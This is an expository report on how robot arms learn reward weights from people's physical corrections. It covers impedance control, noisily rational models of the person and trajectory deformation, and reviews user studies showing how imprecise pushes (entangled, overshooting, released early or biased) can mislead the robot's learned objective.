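# How imprecise physical corrections mislead a robot's learned objective

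## What does a robot learn when a person pushes it?

Physical human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with people and machines working close enough to touch. Most work in the field has been about safety, meaning how a robot arm should yield when someone bumps into it or grabs it. Newer work also treats touch as a way of teaching. A person who sees a robot arm doing a task badly can push, pull or twist it towards something better, and the robot can learn from this physical correction by revising the objective it uses to plan its motion, without anyone writing code. But people push imprecisely, and a robot that treats every part of a push as intentional can learn preferences that nobody has.

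The example used throughout is a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table, past a person sitting nearby. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of the subject around this task. Suppose the arm keeps the mug upright and stays clear of the person, but carries the mug so high that it would break if it slipped. The person reaches out and presses the arm down.

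### Features, weights and the objective

A feature is a measurable aspect of the task. In the mug example, the features are height above the table, tilt of the mug, and distance to the person. The robot can compute each feature from its current position, and Losey and colleagues scale each one to lie between 0 and 1. A path, written ξ, is the sequence of positions the arm passes through from start to goal. A feature count is the sum of a feature's values over the whole path, and Φ(ξ) is the list of all the feature counts.

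The reward weights, written θ, are numbers that say how much each feature matters and in which direction. A negative weight on height means "lower is better"; a positive weight on distance means "farther is better". The total reward of a path is then

R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

where the dot means: multiply each feature count by its weight and add the results. Features and weights together make up the robot's objective, and the robot's planner searches for the path with the highest total.

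Changing a single weight can change which path the arm takes. In an invented example, a high, level path has feature counts of 6 for height, 0 for tilt and 5 for distance, and a low, slightly tilted path has counts of 2, 1 and 4. With weights of −2, −3 and +1, the high path scores −7 and the low path −3, so the arm takes the low path. If only the weight on tilt changes, from −3 to −10, the low path's score drops to −10 and the arm takes the high path, even though the weight on height is the same.

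This setup assumes that the robot has the right list of features and lacks only the weights. It also assumes that a weighted sum of those features can express what people want, which is not always true. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, consider a preference for avoiding a laptop only while the robot carries an open cup. Separate weights on "near the laptop" and "cup is open" cannot express this preference, so the designer would have to add a feature for the combination. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, still use a weighted sum for learning from demonstrations.

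Why bother with weights, when the robot could simply memorise the corrected motion? Because weights carry over. Losey and colleagues give the case of a person who corrects the arm closer to one table: a robot that has learned a weight will also pass closer to a second table, which the person never mentioned. (A wrong weight carries over just as well, which is why the errors in this report matter beyond the moment of the push.)

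### An arm that yields and then forgets

The standard way to make an arm safe to touch is impedance control, which Hogan proposed in 1985. The controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. In the version that Losey and colleagues give, the motion obeys

M(q̈ − q̈ᵣ) + B(q̇ − q̇ᵣ) + K(q − qᵣ) = u

Here q is the arm's actual joint position, qᵣ is the planned one, and u is the torque the person applies; one dot marks velocity and two mark acceleration. The designer chooses the apparent inertia M, damping B and stiffness K. If the person holds the arm at a steady offset, the first two terms vanish and the offset equals the applied torque divided by the stiffness. A lower K therefore makes the arm feel softer. When the person lets go, u is zero and the stiffness term pulls the arm back to its plan.

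*Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review, describes the same spring-and-damper relation as the usual way to regulate contact forces. *Task and Joint Space Dual-Arm Compliant Control* (2025) gives an example with a seven-jointed Kinova arm. When an operator pushes the fourth joint, midway along the arm, the joint gives way but the gripper stays in place. When the operator lets go, the arm returns to its starting joint configuration.

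This response is right for safety, but it doesn't correct the height of the mug. When the person presses the arm down and lets go, the mug rises back to its original height, which was too high. To keep it low, the person has to hold the arm down all the way to the table, and do so again next time.

### From disturbance to evidence

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued that this behaviour misinterprets the push. Impedance control treats the push as a disturbance, as do other common reactions, such as stopping or going limp so that the person can move the arm freely. In each case, the robot's objective stays the same. But the planned path was already the best one under that objective, and the person intervened anyway. If the person did so on purpose, the objective must be wrong, and the push is evidence about what it should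 have been.

The "on purpose" carries a lot of weight here. An elbow that knocks the arm in passing has nothing to teach it.

Bajcsy and colleagues treat learning from pushes as an inference problem. The person knows the true weights θ, the robot does not, and each push is evidence about them. They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of acting while part of the situation is hidden. Solving one exactly takes far too long for an arm that has to respond while the person is still touching it, so they keep a single best estimate of θ instead of a full probability distribution. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to guess the path the person wanted (trajectory deformation), updates its weights based on the difference in feature counts between the two paths, and plans again.

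Inferring an objective from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and earlier methods had already done this from corrected paths. Those methods aimed to improve the next attempt, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the arm to finish the current one properly.

The robot still uses impedance control, so the arm yields as before, but the path it springs back to changes. Losey and colleagues replan the whole path from its starting point, rather than from the arm's current position, to preserve the resistance. If the plan always began at the current position, the controller would never pull the arm back, and the person could not feel whether the robot still needed correcting.

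### What the robot assumes about the person

To infer a set of weights from a push, the robot needs an assumption about how people choose their pushes. The usual one is that people are noisily rational. They tend to choose pushes that lead to a high reward by their own standards and take little effort. Any push is possible, but better ones are more probable. The penalty for effort grows with the square of the force, so a slight improvement does not justify a hard push. When the robot reasons about whole paths, the penalty applies to the distance between its own path and the one it infers the person wanted.

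*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the general form, which covers physical corrections as well as demonstrations, comparisons and switching the robot off. Leaving the effort penalty aside, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where the reward is that of the resulting path. The coefficient β sets how closely the person's choices follow reward. If one push leads to a path with one more unit of reward than another push does, it is about 2.7 times as probable when β is 1, and about 20 times as probable when β is 3. At β = 0 every push is equally probable, so the robot can learn nothing from any of them, which is the old view of a push as a disturbance. Some later methods estimate β from the push itself and use it as a measure of confidence, based on how well the features the robot knows explain the push.

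Jeon and colleagues justify this formula by deriving it as the description that assumes the least about someone who settles for a choice that is, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. Psychologists and economists have also long used it.

The problem is the set of options the robot assumes the person chose from. For a physical correction, Jeon and colleagues take these to be every displacement of the arm the person could have applied at that moment, and they warn that a robot that gets such an unstated set of options wrong may infer the wrong reward. Under this assumption, a person who cared about tilt would seldom choose a push that tips the mug, because they could have chosen one that lowered it and kept it level, which would have scored higher. So if the mug does tip, the robot has to count that as evidence that the person doesn't mind tilting, or even likes it. The model allows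 for errors, but only ones that become rarer the more they reduce the reward, so it doesn't account for a person whose wrist rolls every time they press down.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested one part of the rational model against the behavior of real people. They collected 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into matching holes, then trained a network to predict whether and when a person would intervene. One version received only the optimality measure that the rational model implies. Another also received six features of the motion, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the goal, and it predicted interventions better. Removing the optimality measure from this fuller version made its predictions worse for most of the ranges tested, so people do respond to something like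 reward, among other things. However, the test measured optimality only by path length. It also examined when people push, so it provides little evidence about whether the direction of a push fits the model.

Other recent work loosens the assumption. Merker and colleagues, writing about demonstrations, give each feature its own β. They doubt that a single β can hold for all features, since people have limited attention and some aspects of a motion are physically harder to control than others. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume that a corrected motion is better than what the robot was about to do, but not that it is what the person ideally wants. This weaker assumption is probably safer, but it does not settle which of the changed features made the corrected motion better.

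### The first test with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the idea on a seven-jointed Kinova JACO2 arm with ten participants from the Berkeley community, aged 18 to 34, all with technical backgrounds. Each participant worked with one version of the robot that learned from pushes and replanned during the task, and another that used only impedance control. The researchers balanced the order of the two versions across the group.

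The arm carried a cup in all three tasks and started each one with a wrong objective. In the first it let the cup tilt, in the second it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it passed over a laptop. After a practice task in which the arm came too close to their body, participants attempted each task twice with each version. Because the researchers could not know participants' private preferences, they chose the correct objective themselves, showed participants the original and desired paths beforehand, and asked them to get the arm to follow the desired path with as little intervention as possible.

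Learning outperformed impedance control on all three objective measures. Participants applied less total force (F(1,116) = 86.29) and spent less time in contact with the arm (F(1,116) = 75.52). The executed path also had a lower cost, meaning that the feature in question ended up closer to its ideal value (F(1,116) = 21.85; p < 0.0001 for all three measures). Participants did slightly better on a second attempt with impedance control but not with learning, perhaps because people get used to the simpler robot more easily.

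The survey used a seven-point scale, on which higher scores are better throughout:

| Participants' rating | Impedance control | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | <0.0001 |
| It took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | <0.0001 |
| It collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | <0.0001 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Its response was unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

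The last two rows show that people thought the learning robot understood them far better than one that ignored them, yet found it no more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". The robot did what people wanted, but its behavior didn't make clear what it had learned from the push.

The study's ten participants, all technically trained, were a small and unrepresentative group, and a robot that forgets every push is easy to beat when the measure is how often people have to push. Still, the differences were large, and the study gave a good reason to learn from pushes at all. It could not show a robot learning the wrong thing about a second feature, because only one weight was free to change. The objective in each task held just two features, the length of the path (which the researchers labelled "velocity") and the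 one that needed correcting. If a participant tipped the cup while pressing it towards the table, the objective had no feature to represent the tilt.

### The whole push, and the part that was meant

If the robot has all the features of the mug example, it loses that protection. When the person presses down to lower the mug, their hand also rolls a little, which tilts the mug, and pulls the arm in towards the body. The robot receives only a set of torques at its joints, which don't show which part of the push the person intended.

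Bajcsy and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that realistic objectives have more features, that a push may be informative about only some of the weights, and that the robot would have to work out which. Their next paper, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), starts from the observation that real users do not change only what they want to correct. Eight years later, Ngui and colleagues open with the same difficulty. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the robot could mistake any of these changes for the purpose of the correction.

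Corrections can be noisy, sparse or entangled, and a single push may have all three problems. Noisy corrections scatter around what the person meant, so with enough of them the errors tend to cancel. Sparse corrections are too few for their errors to average out, and they leave most features unaddressed. An entangled correction changes more features than the person intended, as when pressing the mug down also tips it.

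## In what ways are people's pushes imprecise?

A push can differ from what the person meant in four ways. People may change something by accident, such as tipping a mug while pressing it down, or they may push too far, let go too early, or fix only the most noticeable fault. The evidence for these errors is uneven. Researchers have measured parts of some in the laboratory, mention others only in passing, and sometimes program the error into a simulated person.

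### Changing several features at once

Six numbers describe a gripper's placement, three for its position and three for its orientation. A person who grasps the gripper can change all six at once. To lower only the mug's height, they have to change one number and keep the other five steady while the arm is moving. On an arm with seven joints, a push may also change the arm's posture, even if the mug stays where it is.

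Losey and colleagues observed the problem in practice but did not measure it. *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) comes a little closer to measuring it. In that study, 34 students with no background in robotics guided a humanoid robot's seven-jointed arm by hand. In one condition the robot recorded the whole movement. In another it recorded only keyframes, the poses at which the student said "Record frame". Two animation experts rated the gestures the robot had learned, such as a salute and a throw, and judged the keyframe versions closer to perfect (p = 0.03). Akgun and colleagues attributed part of the difference to how hard it is to move such an arm smoothly. According to *Characterizing Input Methods* (2019), Muxfeldt and colleagues saw a related effect in assembly work, where guiding a robot by hand distorted people's strategies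 compared with more natural ways of showing them.

Experiments on human movement give firmer numbers. In *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction* (Edraki, Serré and colleagues, 2026), 59 students held a handle while a robot moved it around a horizontal ellipse, 30 cm long and 10 cm wide, once every three seconds. Their task was to follow the handle without pushing or dragging it. A buzzer sounded if they loosened their grip, so nobody could succeed by barely holding on. They still exerted about 1 to 2 newtons, the weight of 100 to 200 grams, and they pushed across the path as well as along it.

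How hard they pushed depended on how the robot's speed changed. People moving freely slow down in bends and speed up on straighter stretches, with their speed proportional to the radius of the curve raised to a power of about one third. Stray forces were lowest when the robot kept to this pattern. They rose when it moved at a constant speed, as robots commonly do, and when it exaggerated the pattern by using a power of two thirds. Maurice, Huber and colleagues (2017), in *Velocity-curvature patterns limit human-robot physical interaction*, had already found that people push less against a robot that moves like a person. With extensive practice and better feedback, their participants pushed less hard on the unnatural patterns, but never less than on the natural one.

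A force threshold can filter out light accidental contact. In one experiment in *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons had their robot ignore any force under 4.5 newtons, which is enough to exclude a person resting a hand on the arm. But once the total force exceeds the threshold, any unintended part of the push gets through with the rest.

These results don't cover the tipping mug. Edraki and colleagues measured forces but not twisting, and their handle turned freely about its vertical axis, so a rolling wrist would not show up in their data. Their students were also following a robot, not correcting one. Still, people who try to exert no force exert a little anyway, so someone concentrating on pressing down will probably push in some other direction too.

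### Pushing too far

In their study of how people correct errors, Pang and colleagues set the stiffness of an impedance-controlled arm to 300 newtons per metre, so holding the arm 10 cm off its path takes 30 newtons, about the weight of 3 kg. The person has to build up that force and then stop at the right moment. If the robot replans during the push, the point the arm springs back to moves in the direction of the push, and the resistance drops while the person is still pressing. One would expect people to overshoot as a result, but so far this is only an inference from the mechanics.

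West, Hermus and colleagues (2022) measured the underlying weakness, poor control of force on a moving object, in *Dynamic Primitives Limit Human Force Regulation During Motion*. They asked eleven people to push a handle forwards with a constant 5 newtons as it travelled around an ellipse of the same size. In half of the blocks of trials, a screen showed them the target and the force they were applying. Their typical error (the root mean square, which counts pushing too hard and too softly alike) was between 3.1 and 3.9 newtons in every block, more than half of the target force. They improved over the first few trials, but further practice made no consistent difference. Neither did the screen, and Edraki and colleagues suspect this was because it showed a bar moving up and down while the hand moved around a horizontal ellipse.

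On an arm with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, an error of 3.5 newtons shifts the gripper by a little over a centimetre. At 100 newtons per metre, which Pang and colleagues used for two directions of movement in a later experiment, the same error shifts the gripper by 3.5 centimetres. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the handle in the West experiment did not yield. A shift of one centimetre hardly matters for the height of a mug, but it could matter a good deal for the mug's distance from a glass next to it.

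People also vary their force for reasons that have little to do with distance. Pang and colleagues had eight participants correct a robot arm that put a peg in a hole, poured from a cup, and drew and erased a square. The arm made preset errors, some harmless and some dangerous, in random order. The average force differed strongly between types of error in all three tasks. This may be partly because bad errors took the arm further off course, so people had to push harder against the spring to bring it back. But participants also pushed on runs with no error, sometimes harder than on runs where the robot failed the task, so the spring can't fully explain the force they used. Pang and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect errors and stepped in even when there were none.

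If a robot bends its path in proportion to the force, as Pang and colleagues' robot did, a startled shove changes the path more than a calm push, even if both people want the arm in the same place. The researchers recorded force and duration but did not report how often the arm ended up beyond the point the person wanted.

### Letting go early

People may also stop pushing too soon because holding an arm against its spring takes effort. Once the arm is heading the right way, they may feel that they have shown the robot what they want. The noisily rational model allows for this by penalizing effort, but the penalty is an assumption about people. Instructions to intervene as little as possible, like those in Bajcsy and colleagues' experiment, also encourage short pushes.

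In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trade precision against effort. The same Yale group did the later work on correction timing. Sixty people each supervised 64 trials in which a seven-jointed Kinova arm placed coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could grab the arm and redirect it whenever they chose.

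The researchers varied the robot's competence and its style of motion. A competent robot was on course to succeed in 75% of trials and an incompetent one in 25%. In half of the failures, the robot would have put the shape in a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it would have missed the holes. Its motion was predictable (short and efficient), legible (exaggerated so that an observer could tell early where it was going) or illegible (starting out towards holes it would not visit). This made six conditions with ten people in each. The robot followed fixed paths and everyone received the maximum payment, but the researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that successful trials would earn them more money.

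Effort was the torque a person applied, added up over their first correction in a trial. Precision was how close the gripper came to the correct position and angle by the end of that correction. The correlations between the two were:

| Robot's motion | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Illegible | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Legible | 0.07 | 0.01 |

A value of 1 would mean that more effort always went with more precision, and 0 that the two had no consistent relation. All six values are positive, which Wang and colleagues take as support for the assumed trade-off. The support is weak, since even the largest value accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how trials rank, and by the usual approximation only the two largest differ clearly from zero. That approximation also treats every trial as independent, as Wang and colleagues did in their analyses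 of effort and timing. They acknowledge that each person contributed many corrections, which probably resemble each other, so the statistics may look more certain than they are.

The study's design may explain why the link between effort and precision was so weak. The arm followed the person's hand readily, and after release it continued on its own to the nearest hole. A participant could therefore let go early and the arm would still reach the right hole, as long as that hole was the nearest. We can't tell how often this happened, because the study measured precision as distance from the correct position, regardless of direction. Someone who stopped 2 cm short scored the same as someone who went 2 cm too far.

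### Correcting only what stands out

A person watching a robot tends to focus on whatever the task is about. Akgun and colleagues saw this when their students used keyframes to teach skills with a definite goal, such as touching a point or pushing a block through a hole. Students commonly recorded the poses that led to the goal and forgot the ones that would steer the arm around obstacles. They added these in a second demonstration, after watching the robot hit something. This is good evidence that people overlook a feature until it causes a visible problem, but Akgun and colleagues mention it in passing and give no count. They also hadn't explicitly told the students to avoid collisions, so some may not have minded them.

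Twenty-two of the students went on to edit keyframes, stepping through a recorded skill and changing, adding or deleting one pose at a time. In the last condition, they began with a ready-made skill that narrowly failed, for example by touching a spot a few centimetres from the target. Fourteen succeeded fully, six succeeded partly and two failed. When the students had taught with keyframes from scratch, only 9 of 34 had succeeded fully. Editing always came last, so practice explains some of the improvement. Still, eight of the 22 fell short with as much time as they liked and a robot that ignored every stray movement between poses, so shaky hands during a movement are evidently not the only source of bad corrections.

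People can also miss a fault or correct one that isn't there. Wang and colleagues report that participants left about 11% of the incompetent robot's failures uncorrected, but only 3% of the competent robot's (p < 0.0001). Participants also interrupted 10% of the trials in which the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with about 2% for the incompetent robot (p = 0.017). Legibility made no significant difference to either figure. The researchers had predicted the opposite of both results because they expected people to trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

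However, these percentages do not fit the number of corrections in the paper. At the stated rates, the 30 people with the incompetent robot would have made about 1,290 corrections and the 30 with the competent robot about 610. The paper lists 1,411 and 539. Lost recordings could explain the lower count for the competent robot, but not why the count for the incompetent robot is more than 120 too high.

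The counts fit much better if the labels of two measures were swapped. The 11% and 3% would then be the share of *uncorrected trials* that were failures, which would be higher for the incompetent robot simply because it fails three times as often. The other measure's figures, about 4% and 7%, would be the true rates of missed failures, and people would have missed more of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers first predicted. This is an inference from arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues may have an explanation for the mismatch. In their later paper, Wang and Fitzgerald conclude from the study that people's decisions to intervene do not always match the robot's actual success or failure, which is the safer conclusion until the mismatch is resolved.

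The timing results do not depend on these rates. With predictable or legible motion, people stepped in sooner when the robot was competent, after about 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 14.3 seconds (predictable) and 14.8 seconds (legible) for the incompetent robot. The trials were short, so even this small difference mattered. The competent robot had around 15% of its planned path left when people corrected it, while the incompetent robot had less than 5%, so a push could change only the very end of its movement.

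Pang and colleagues likewise found a delay, typically of two to four seconds between the start of an error and the first push, and it tended to be shorter for dangerous errors than for failures of the task. This fits the idea that people respond first to what is most alarming. Neither experiment, though, set two faults of different kinds against each other in the same run and recorded which one people chose to fix, so the forgotten obstacles remain the closest evidence for this pattern. (Timing can also be a source of information for the robot, but that is a separate matter.)

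### Random error and consistent bias

When a robot learns from several pushes, random errors tend to average out, but an error that the person repeats every time does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone lowers the mug 16 times and each time also shifts it sideways, typically by 4 cm, at random to the left or right. The average sideways shift will typically be about 1 cm, because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pushes. If the same person also pulls the mug 3 cm towards their body every time, the average pull after 16 pushes is still 3 cm, and more pushes only make the robot more confident in a preference that the person doesn't have.

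People make both random and biased errors, but the movement experiments found a good deal of bias. In Edraki and colleagues' data, the pattern of stray forces differed between students, but each student repeated their own pattern lap after lap. West and colleagues found that errors rose and fell with the handle's position, peaking every half-lap. Five of their participants pushed hardest at one end of the ellipse and six at the other. West and colleagues concluded that people cannot control force independently of motion, as some robots can.

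Part of the bias is common to everyone. When the robot moved at constant speed, the students in Edraki and colleagues' study dragged it back and pressed outwards more as it swung faster through the bends. When it exaggerated the natural pattern, they pushed it forwards and inwards instead. The weight of the arm seems to be one cause, since some of the same rise and fall in force appeared when the researchers replaced the person with a 3 kg mass, about as heavy as a human arm. A designer who knows how the robot is moving could in principle predict this common part and subtract it. The part that varies from person to person is harder to remove, because the robot would have to learn each person's habits.

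People do not seem to lose these habits through repetition alone. In a second experiment, Edraki and colleagues had 41 of the students do 80 practice trials a day for three days. Those who saw a cursor turn red when they pushed too hard improved on the two unnatural patterns. Those who had to rely on touch, as someone correcting a robot at home would, did not improve on any pattern.

The pull towards one's own body, the usual example of bias in research on learning from corrections, has weaker support than these forces. It is plausible, because a person who presses down with a straight arm swings the hand in an arc around the shoulder, and below shoulder height the arc leads back towards the body. But Losey and colleagues build the pull into a simulated person to see how it affects a learning rule. The forces that Edraki and colleagues measured ran towards or away from the centre of an ellipse,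 so they can't confirm a pull towards the body. Whether such a pull leads the robot to learn a false preference for keeping the mug close depends on how the robot turns the push into weights.

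## How is a short push turned into a whole intended path?

A feature count sums a feature over a whole path, so the robot needs a second complete path to compare with its own. A push lasts only a moment. When a person presses down on the mug halfway to the table, the robot measures the torques at its joints at that instant. These torques indicate the direction and strength of the push, but not how high the mug should be two seconds later.

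The robot could in principle score a push by the reward of everything that follows, but that calculation is too slow to run while someone is still touching the arm. Losey and colleagues instead have the robot first turn the push into an intended path. The robot, not the person, constructs this path from a single force and a rule for extending it, so a bad rule can introduce errors that were not in the push.

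### Bending the path ahead

The idea of extending a push this way comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017). Losey and O'Malley wanted an arm under impedance control to change its upcoming path in response to a push, so that the person would not have to hold it off course the whole time. They were not trying to learn an objective from the push.

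The derivation covers one coordinate at a time, such as height, over the next τ seconds of the path. Waypoints are positions equally spaced in time along this stretch. Let γ be the list of planned positions, γ̃ the list after bending, and V = γ̃ − γ the displacement of each waypoint.

The person should not feel a jolt where the bend begins or ends. The force from the arm's spring and damper depends on the planned position and velocity, so both must stay the same at the ends of the bent stretch. Two neighbouring waypoints determine a velocity, so the stretch's first two and last two waypoints must stay fixed.

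Many bends meet this condition. Losey and O'Malley choose the one with the lowest energy, which, apart from a constant, is

E = −F · V + (1/2α) VᵀRV

The first term is the work done by the person's force, which is the sum of the force times the displacement at each waypoint. Its minus sign means that a bend in the direction of the push lowers the energy. The second term penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The matrix R makes VᵀRV proportional to the sum of the squared jerks along the bend, and the constant α sets the trade-off between following the push and keeping jerk low. Losey and O'Malley penalise jerk because people's reaching movements have low jerk, so a low-jerk bend should feel natural.

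F lists the force at every waypoint in the stretch, but the robot has measured only the first. Losey and O'Malley fill in the rest with the same value, as if the person will keep pushing exactly as they are now. They cite an earlier experiment in which simple predictions of people's inputs worked better than complex ones. Even so, a light tap and a long, gentle push produce the same bend in their first instant.

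With the ends fixed, the lowest-energy path is

γ̃ = γ + μδHf

where f is the current force, δ is the time between waypoints, and H is a list of numbers that forms a smooth hump, starting and ending at zero. The robot can compute H once in advance. The designer sets μ, which determines how far the path bends for a given force. Doubling the force doubles the bend.

The robot repeats the calculation at every waypoint, so the bends add up while the person keeps pushing. After the person lets go, the path rejoins the original within τ seconds. A larger τ makes the bend longer and bigger.

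### Accidental contact and a test with people

The derivation assumes every force is deliberate, but accidental contact or a collision with an unseen object would also bend the path. Losey and O'Malley therefore recommend filtering the force first. In their experiment, they used a minimum-force threshold and a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes so that a sharp knock has little effect. Other researchers they cite require the force to stay above a threshold for a set time. The robot can also reject a bent path that would exceed a joint's limits or hit a known obstacle, and keep its previous path.

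These filters, like the force threshold in Pang and colleagues' experiment, don't remove the unintended part of a firm push. If the person's wrist rolls throughout the push, the twist is slow and steady, so a low-pass filter lets it through.

Ten people tested the method on the OpenWrist, an exoskeleton for wrist rehabilitation. They moved two joints of the device to steer a ring around a circle on a screen. Without their input, the robot would have followed the circle through two obstacles it had no information about, so the participants had to steer around them. Each participant used impedance control with and without deformation, and half started with each version. They practised each version for 50 laps and then did 15 more, of which the researchers analysed the last ten.

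| Average per lap | Impedance control alone | With deformation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque applied, added up over the lap | 4.64 | 2.25 | <0.001 |
| Time spent pushing | 57.9% | 20.8% | <0.001 |
| Time in contact with an obstacle | 0.71% | 1.41% | 0.260 |
| Tracking error away from obstacles (radians) | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| Smoothness (closer to zero is smoother) | −2.91 | −2.66 | 0.027 |

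Deformation halved the effort and made the motion smoother. Losey and O'Malley conclude that it didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, but ten people are too few to support that. The tracking error was more than two-thirds higher with deformation, and a p-value of 0.073 doesn't show that the difference was due to chance.

They measured this error only on parts of the circle well clear of the obstacles, where nobody had a reason to leave it. Each bend lasted 1.25 seconds, about a fifth of a lap, so some of the extra error may have come from bends that were still moving the ring off course after it had passed the obstacle.

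### The simpler form used for learning

When Bajcsy and colleagues turned to learning from pushes, they reduced the deformation to one line:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned path and ξ_h is the intended path. U_h has one entry per waypoint, equal to the person's push at the current instant and zero at every other instant, so the method no longer assumes that the push will continue. As before, μ sets the size of the bend.

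The matrix A determines how the push changes the rest of the path. It defines a norm, which measures the size of a change to the path, and its inverse spreads the push over the waypoints accordingly. Bajcsy and colleagues used a norm based on acceleration. Losey and colleagues later used the velocity norm, under which a change is large if neighbouring waypoints move by different amounts.

Take the height of the mug, with five waypoints between a fixed start and a fixed goal. The matrix for the velocity norm is

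```
 2  −1   0   0   0
−1   2  −1   0   0
 0  −1   2  −1   0
 0   0  −1   2  −1
 0   0   0  −1   2
```

Suppose μ is 1 and the person presses down with one unit of force at the middle waypoint, so that U_h is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), with downwards as positive. The robot needs the displacements that A maps to U_h. Each row of A doubles one waypoint's displacement and subtracts those of its neighbours. The displacements 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 work. The middle row gives 2 × 1.5 − 1 − 1 = 1, the second gives 2 × 1 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, and the other rows also give 0. The displaced path forms a V with its lowest point at the push. If the height feature is each waypoint's height, the height count falls by 4.5, the sum of the displacements.

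Now suppose the person gives the same push at the first waypoint. The displacements are about 0.83, 0.67, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, which add up to only 2.5. The person pressed just as hard and wanted the mug just as low, but the robot infers little more than half as much change in height as before. The change in a weight is proportional to the change in its feature count, so the timing of the push alone also reduces what the robot learns to little more than half.

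Under this rule, a push near the end of the path would also hardly change the height count. People in the Yale study tended to correct the incompetent robot at that point.

This happens because the formula treats the path like a string pinned at both ends, which moves less if someone presses near a pin. The effect disappears if the robot uses the hand's position instead of its force. If the path must pass one unit lower at the waypoint the person moved, and the velocity norm spreads that change along the rest of the path, the displacements add up to 3 whichever of the five waypoints it was.

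### Moving a single waypoint

*Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) uses this position-based version. The robot looks for the path closest to its current one that passes through the corrected point and keeps the same start and goal. The measure of closeness depends on A. With the ordinary Euclidean norm, which adds up the squared displacements without linking neighbouring waypoints, the closest path is the old one with a single waypoint moved.

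*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier method in which the robot changes only the waypoint a person corrects. People first watch the planned path in a simulator. On a Baxter robot, they can then hold the wrist, which makes the arm feel weightless, and move one waypoint to a better place. On a PR2 robot, they drag a marker on a screen. The edit only has to improve the path slightly.

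In the mug example, an edit that lowers only the middle waypoint by 1.5 units reduces the height count by 1.5, compared with 4.5 for the V-shaped bend. The pattern of the change matters more than its size, since the designer can adjust how strongly the robot learns from each correction. A slip in the edit affects only that waypoint, but the mug has to drop suddenly and climb back. By the velocity norm, this is three times as large a change as the V-shaped bend. Zhang and Dragan accept single-waypoint edits for paths with a few widely spaced waypoints. On a smooth path with many waypoints, they argue, people probably don't want such a jerk, and it may cancel out the improvement they intended.

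In a study comparing the two interpretations, 26 Berkeley students taught a JACO2 arm to carry a cup low over the table and away from a laptop. Participants chose a waypoint and moved the arm there by hand, up to five times with each interpretation. After each correction, they rated how well the resulting path matched what they had in mind. They gave better ratings when the robot used the velocity norm (F(1,22) = 37.12, p < 0.0001), and its planned paths also came closer to the ideal (F(1,277) = 48.33, p < 0.0001). The improvement in the planned paths was clear in one of the two layouts and only marginal in the other.

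So people who move one point usually want the path around it to move too. (The researchers had shown participants the ideal path beforehand, so the result says less about how people correct a robot when they have only a rough preference.)

Zhang and Dragan tested spreading in simulated random scenes, with 25 scenes for each combination of the number of object types and the number of copies. Spreading a correction widely worked best in simple scenes. In cluttered ones, it also moved the path relative to objects unrelated to the correction, so the robot changed its weights for those objects too. Zhang and Dragan say their method's biggest limitation is that it requires choosing one norm in advance.

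The robot could learn the norm instead. According to the 2026 survey *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, Dragan and colleagues found in 2015 that a norm learned from demonstrations reproduced new motions more accurately than a default one. A learned norm helps with the typical shape of a movement, but the robot can't use it to determine how far a particular correction should reach.

A designer can also decide which parts of the path stay fixed. In *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (2025), a therapist pushes on a robot that is replaying a patient's movement. The robot inserts a new point into the path just after the moment of the push, adds points that hold the start and end in place, and fits a smooth path through them for the patient's next round.

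### Errors the deformation adds

Suppose the push at the middle waypoint also twists the mug, with 0.4 units of twist for each unit of downward force. The formula spreads the twist just as it spreads the push, giving tilts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The accidental twist lasted an instant, but in the intended path the mug is tilted at every waypoint between the cabinet and the table. The tilt count rises by 1.8, compared with 0.6 if the robot had moved only the middle waypoint.

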